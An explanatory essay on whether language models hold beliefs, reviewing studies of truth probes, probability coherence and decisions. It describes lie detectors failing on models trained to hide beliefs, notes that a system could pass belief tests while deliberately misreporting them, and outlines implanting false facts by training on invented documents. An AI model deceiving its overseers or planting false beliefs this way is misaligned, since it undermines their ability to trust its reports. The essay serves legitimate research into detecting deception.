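Economists can find out what a person believes by paying for forecasts under a rule that rewards honesty. Under one such rule, somebody who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. A woman who is 70 per cent sure of rain can expect 79 cents if she announces 0.7, but only 75 cents if she announces 0.9. A language model can't collect the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore proposed looking inside the network, where researchers can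 read and change every number. They set four conditions for calling an inner state belief-like:

- *Accuracy.* The state should be right about settled matters that the network has had every chance to learn, such as whether Paris is in France. True beliefs should help to explain why the system does well, and a state that was mostly wrong couldn't do that.
- *Coherence.* The state should roughly obey logic and probability theory, and it should stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value.
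- *Uniformity.* Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- *Use.* The network should rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose researchers change the state for "Umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false. If the system then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that state.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. No single condition is enough, because a state could meet it by tracking something other than truth. On settled questions, the true sentences are mostly the ones most Westerners believe, so a state that tracked Western opinion would look accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein think it could look coherent too.

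They concede that many accounts of belief, such as Dennett's, don't require an inner representation of truth, so failing all four conditions would be evidence that a network lacks beliefs only on strong accounts such as Fodor's. They looked at internal representations partly because language models then produced so little behaviour to study. That reason is weaker now that agents work on their own for days.

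### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They run sentences they know to be true or false through the network and record the activations at one layer, or stage of computation. The probe receives only these activations and the true/false labels, and it learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If it also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in those sentences.

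In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were very accurate at classifying the researchers' own test sentences as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues had based on coherence instead of known answers also proved fragile. These probes had not found a state that satisfied the coherence condition.

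Later work suggests that some of this failure came from probing the wrong layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated true from false simple statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. These errors disappeared in the middle layers. The network seems to compute the effect of "not" on a sentence only after several layers.

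Uniformity has held up less well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of dishonesty. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, in which a language model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. So a general signal exists, but researchers can't count on finding it without examples of the kind of lie they want to catch.

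When a language model plays a character, it is unclear whose beliefs a probe should detect. A model playing a conspiracy theorist will assert things that the character believes but that the network treats as false in other conversations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight existing probes could detect the falsehoods in 8,916 answers from three language models playing such characters. Many of the probes failed, particularly at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. Tracking the character's beliefs counts as a failure here because the researchers wanted to detect falsehood, but it would be acceptable if those beliefs were the target.

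The hardest test needs a system whose statements contradict a belief that researchers know it has. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 language models to hold hidden beliefs and checked that the beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and in other tasks. Across 31 language models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, four lie detectors had worked better on the more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that used the written reasoning stayed strong. It scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

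These results support the hypothesis that networks contain much usable information about truth, but not the hypothesis that a network has a single state that marks whatever it believes and can always be read in the same way.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Researchers can test consistency across wordings without examining a model's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who may have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how probable something was and thirteen that called for a decision.

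Some prompts posed the same decision in different words. One has the system test a patient if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent. Another makes missing a case four times as bad as a false alarm. A third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. If *p* is the probability of illness, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is more than 1 − *p*, which again means *p* above 20 per cent. A consistent believer who cares only about the average result will make the same choice all three times.

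Smolin and Wilder then fitted a simple statistical model of each system. In the model, one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, underlies all 16 answers, and the system becomes more likely to act as the number rises. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable systems, the predictions put a pair of answers in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for the less capable systems were much worse. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

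The weaker systems were also sensitive to wording, often acting only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. A cautious person might also treat a bet differently, and the effect had largely disappeared in the strongest systems. For the best systems, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

This is good evidence for the version of the folk-psychological model with degrees of belief, at least for yes-or-no questions that a system answers in one go. It is weaker evidence that a belief is stored anywhere, because the 16 questions were asked separately and the system had to work out its view of the patient afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for the probability several times after each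 piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations on the same network can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts.

### A statement and its negation

Suppose that a system gives a probability of 0.80 to "This patient has kidney disease" and, in another conversation, 0.35 to "This patient does not have kidney disease". Exactly one of the statements is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Instead

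0.80 + 0.35 = 1.15

which is 0.15 too much. If the system bought a ticket on each statement at these prices, and the ticket on the true statement paid 1, it would spend 1.15 and get back 1 whatever the patient's condition.

How much this counts against the belief model depends on the construal. Someone who thinks the network stores one number for the patient has to explain why it appears as 0.80 under one wording and as 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 under the other. She can attribute the excess of 0.15 to errors in the reports. If each report is typically off by 0.1, the errors in two independent reports combine to about 0.14, so chance could easily explain a single excess of 0.15. If the average excess over a hundred such pairs were still 0.15, chance would be a poor explanation, because the typical error in the average would be only about 0.014. She would then have to suppose that something regularly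 pushes the reports up, such as a tendency to agree with whatever sentence the prompt contains.

Someone who only wants to predict the system will have trouble with some decisions. If the system orders a further test whenever the probability of disease is above 0.70, its choice will depend on the wording. With a threshold of 0.50 or 0.90, the wording makes no difference. Predictions based on plain belief aren't affected either, since the system takes the patient to be probably ill under both wordings. The check therefore counts most against the version with exact degrees of belief, even for people who claim nothing about the inside of the network. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses "belief" in this thin sense, for the probability that a language model gives when asked.

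A system that answered 0.5 to everything would also pass the check by accident, because its two answers would always sum to 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses combinations of several judgements, which are harder to satisfy by accident. For example, the probability of rain, plus the probability of wind without rain, minus the probability of rain or wind, should be zero. A system that always answered 0.5 would get 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths point out that its deviations would look rather like human ones.

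People's probabilities are incoherent too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had been active in left-wing causes as a student. About 85 per cent of the people they asked thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true. Nobody concluded that these people had no beliefs about Linda. But people tend to do well on the simplest check. When psychologists ask for the probability of an event and of its negation, the answers usually add up to about 1 on average. If a language model's answers regularly added up to 1.15, it would differ from people in this respect.

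A person who has given two incompatible answers can notice and correct one of them. A language model can do this only if both answers are in the same text. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability. Some didn't add up to 1, some made a broader event less probable than a narrower one it included, and some differed between two descriptions of the same event. Within a single dialogue, the stronger systems mostly followed the rules. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a similar result for the language model Gemma. When a single prompt asked for the probabilities of a dice result and its opposite, and told Gemma to reason before answering, the two almost always added up to 1. Gemma could have subtracted its first answer from 1 to get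 the second, but its answers were also closer to the true probabilities, which subtraction alone wouldn't explain.

Another check involves a fact that nobody has settled yet. If a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being a smoker, and the probability of heart disease is 0.5 for smokers like him and 0.2 for non-smokers, then his overall probability should be

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested this rule, the law of total probability, on seven frontier systems and found that the most coherent was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Longer reasoning didn't account for the persistent failures. They clustered on particular questions, which the systems were also more likely to get wrong. So an investigator can use incoherence as a warning of possible error, even if she doesn't care whether the system really has degrees of belief.

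### Acting on a stated probability

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models could often state accurately how uncertain they were, but behaved as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. When someone says the ice is probably too thin and then walks onto it, we doubt either that he meant it or that he cares about falling in. Similarly, the models' stated probabilities may not be beliefs, or the models may have those beliefs but give the penalties no weight.

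Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested a system's stated belief while assuming only that its preferences depend on what it does and whether the patient is ill. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. Suppose a system says 30 per cent for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease in only one, and patients in that group turn out to be ill more often. Its preferences can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both groups. The diagnoses must have drawn on information that was not reflected in the stated probability.

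They ran GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In all 16 combinations, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. Using the diagnosis as well as the stated probability could reduce the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

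Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the systems were more likely to treat patients as ill when they stated higher probabilities. This clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six were compatible with it but didn't establish it, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the decisions went the wrong way. The researchers point out that a sophisticated enough system could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Doing well on these tests also didn't mean doing well on coherence. All the systems were generally much less coherent than a statistical program trained on the real data, and none was consistently the best.

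These failures differ from being wrong about the world. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) separates whether a system acts on its stated probability from whether that probability is calibrated, meaning that things it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A system can bet exactly in line with its stated confidence and lose steadily because that confidence is too high. The folk-psychological model fits such a system, since people are often consistently wrong.

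### Implanted facts

Persistence is hard to test with ordinary knowledge. If a language model keeps answering that Paris is in France, it may only be repeating what nearly every text says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore gave language models new beliefs, nearly all false, and studied how deeply the models held them.

The researchers chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some were events that supposedly happened after the system's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted recent news, or were technical errors that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three separate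 ways: putting a persuasive case for it in the system's instructions, editing the weights that seemed to link the relevant words, and continuing the system's training on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The invented documents included news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and totaled about 20 million tokens.

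Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs of depth:

- *Generality.* A system that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure in a program for a smart oven, and should allow for it when it estimates what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.
- *Robustness.* It should hold to the figure when told that its training included something false, when asked to find the error in a text that states it, and through four rounds of argument with another language model.
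- *Internal representation.* Probes should classify the new claim as they classify true ones.

Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Instructions worked well until someone applied pressure, and then the belief mostly disappeared. Systems trained on documents passed most of the tests, except on the least plausible facts. Slocum and colleagues also told a system to pretend that a fact was true. It gave the right answers for a while but did poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning, which suggests that the system trained on documents wasn't pretending.

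Longer reasoning made little difference. After six facts were implanted in Qwen3-32B, the model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It reversed its position during the reasoning at most about 10 per cent of the time. In one case its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

Ordinary probes classified most of the trained-in falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for beliefs that came from instructions alone and collapsed under pressure, so passing a probe doesn't show that a belief is deep. The researchers then trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller system, Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in it. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of the invented events set after the training data ended and three of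 the five that contradicted earlier news. Detecting an implanted fact doesn't show that the system disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

The gravity example makes it hardest to say what the system believes. After training, it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text stating the law, it could identify the law as false. People also accept claims in one setting and deny them in another, but few physics students would calculate with a law they could refute on request. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which this system might fail. It judges a belief by whether a language model also answers questions about related facts consistently.

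The language models also formed beliefs differently from people. Some of the training documents began with a warning that they had been inserted to make language models believe something false, but this made little or no difference except for the least plausible facts. It also didn't matter whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. People, too, find a claim more credible after hearing it many times, but most would take some notice if every copy were labeled false. Once the language models had a plausible belief, they held it firmly, but they didn't acquire it by weighing evidence in the way the ordinary belief model predicts.

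### What may change with newer systems

The belief model fits capable recent systems best on consistency across wordings. A user who asks GPT-5.6 Terra how likely something is can use the answer to predict many of its decisions on the same question. The belief model also fits well on persistence when the belief came from training and was plausible to begin with. It fits partly on how beliefs are used, since stated probabilities guide decisions but don't capture everything that goes into them. It fits badly on coherence across separate conversations and on a single inner mark of truth.

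Several of the failures seem to be features of weaker systems. In Smolin and Wilder's study, more capable models showed smaller framing effects, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger language models break some rules of logic and probability less often. Llama 4 Scout's poor results are therefore a bad guide to what a newer system will do, and the refusals to act on uncertainty that researchers reported in January 2026 probably are too. The 2023 results on negation no longer hold for probes in general, but they are still a good reason to test every new probe on negated sentences.

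Incoherence may last longer. *Latent Coherence* found large differences among frontier systems in October 2026, and a system can't reconcile its answers with what it wrote in a conversation it has no access to. An agent that kept a record of its earlier answers could do better without any change to the network.

Implanted beliefs, by contrast, were as strong or stronger in larger models. This held in open-weight families up to 72 billion parameters, and the beliefs were strongest in GPT-4.1, the most capable model that Slocum and colleagues tested. They warn that the trend may not continue, because developers have so far had little reason to train language models to question what they already believe.
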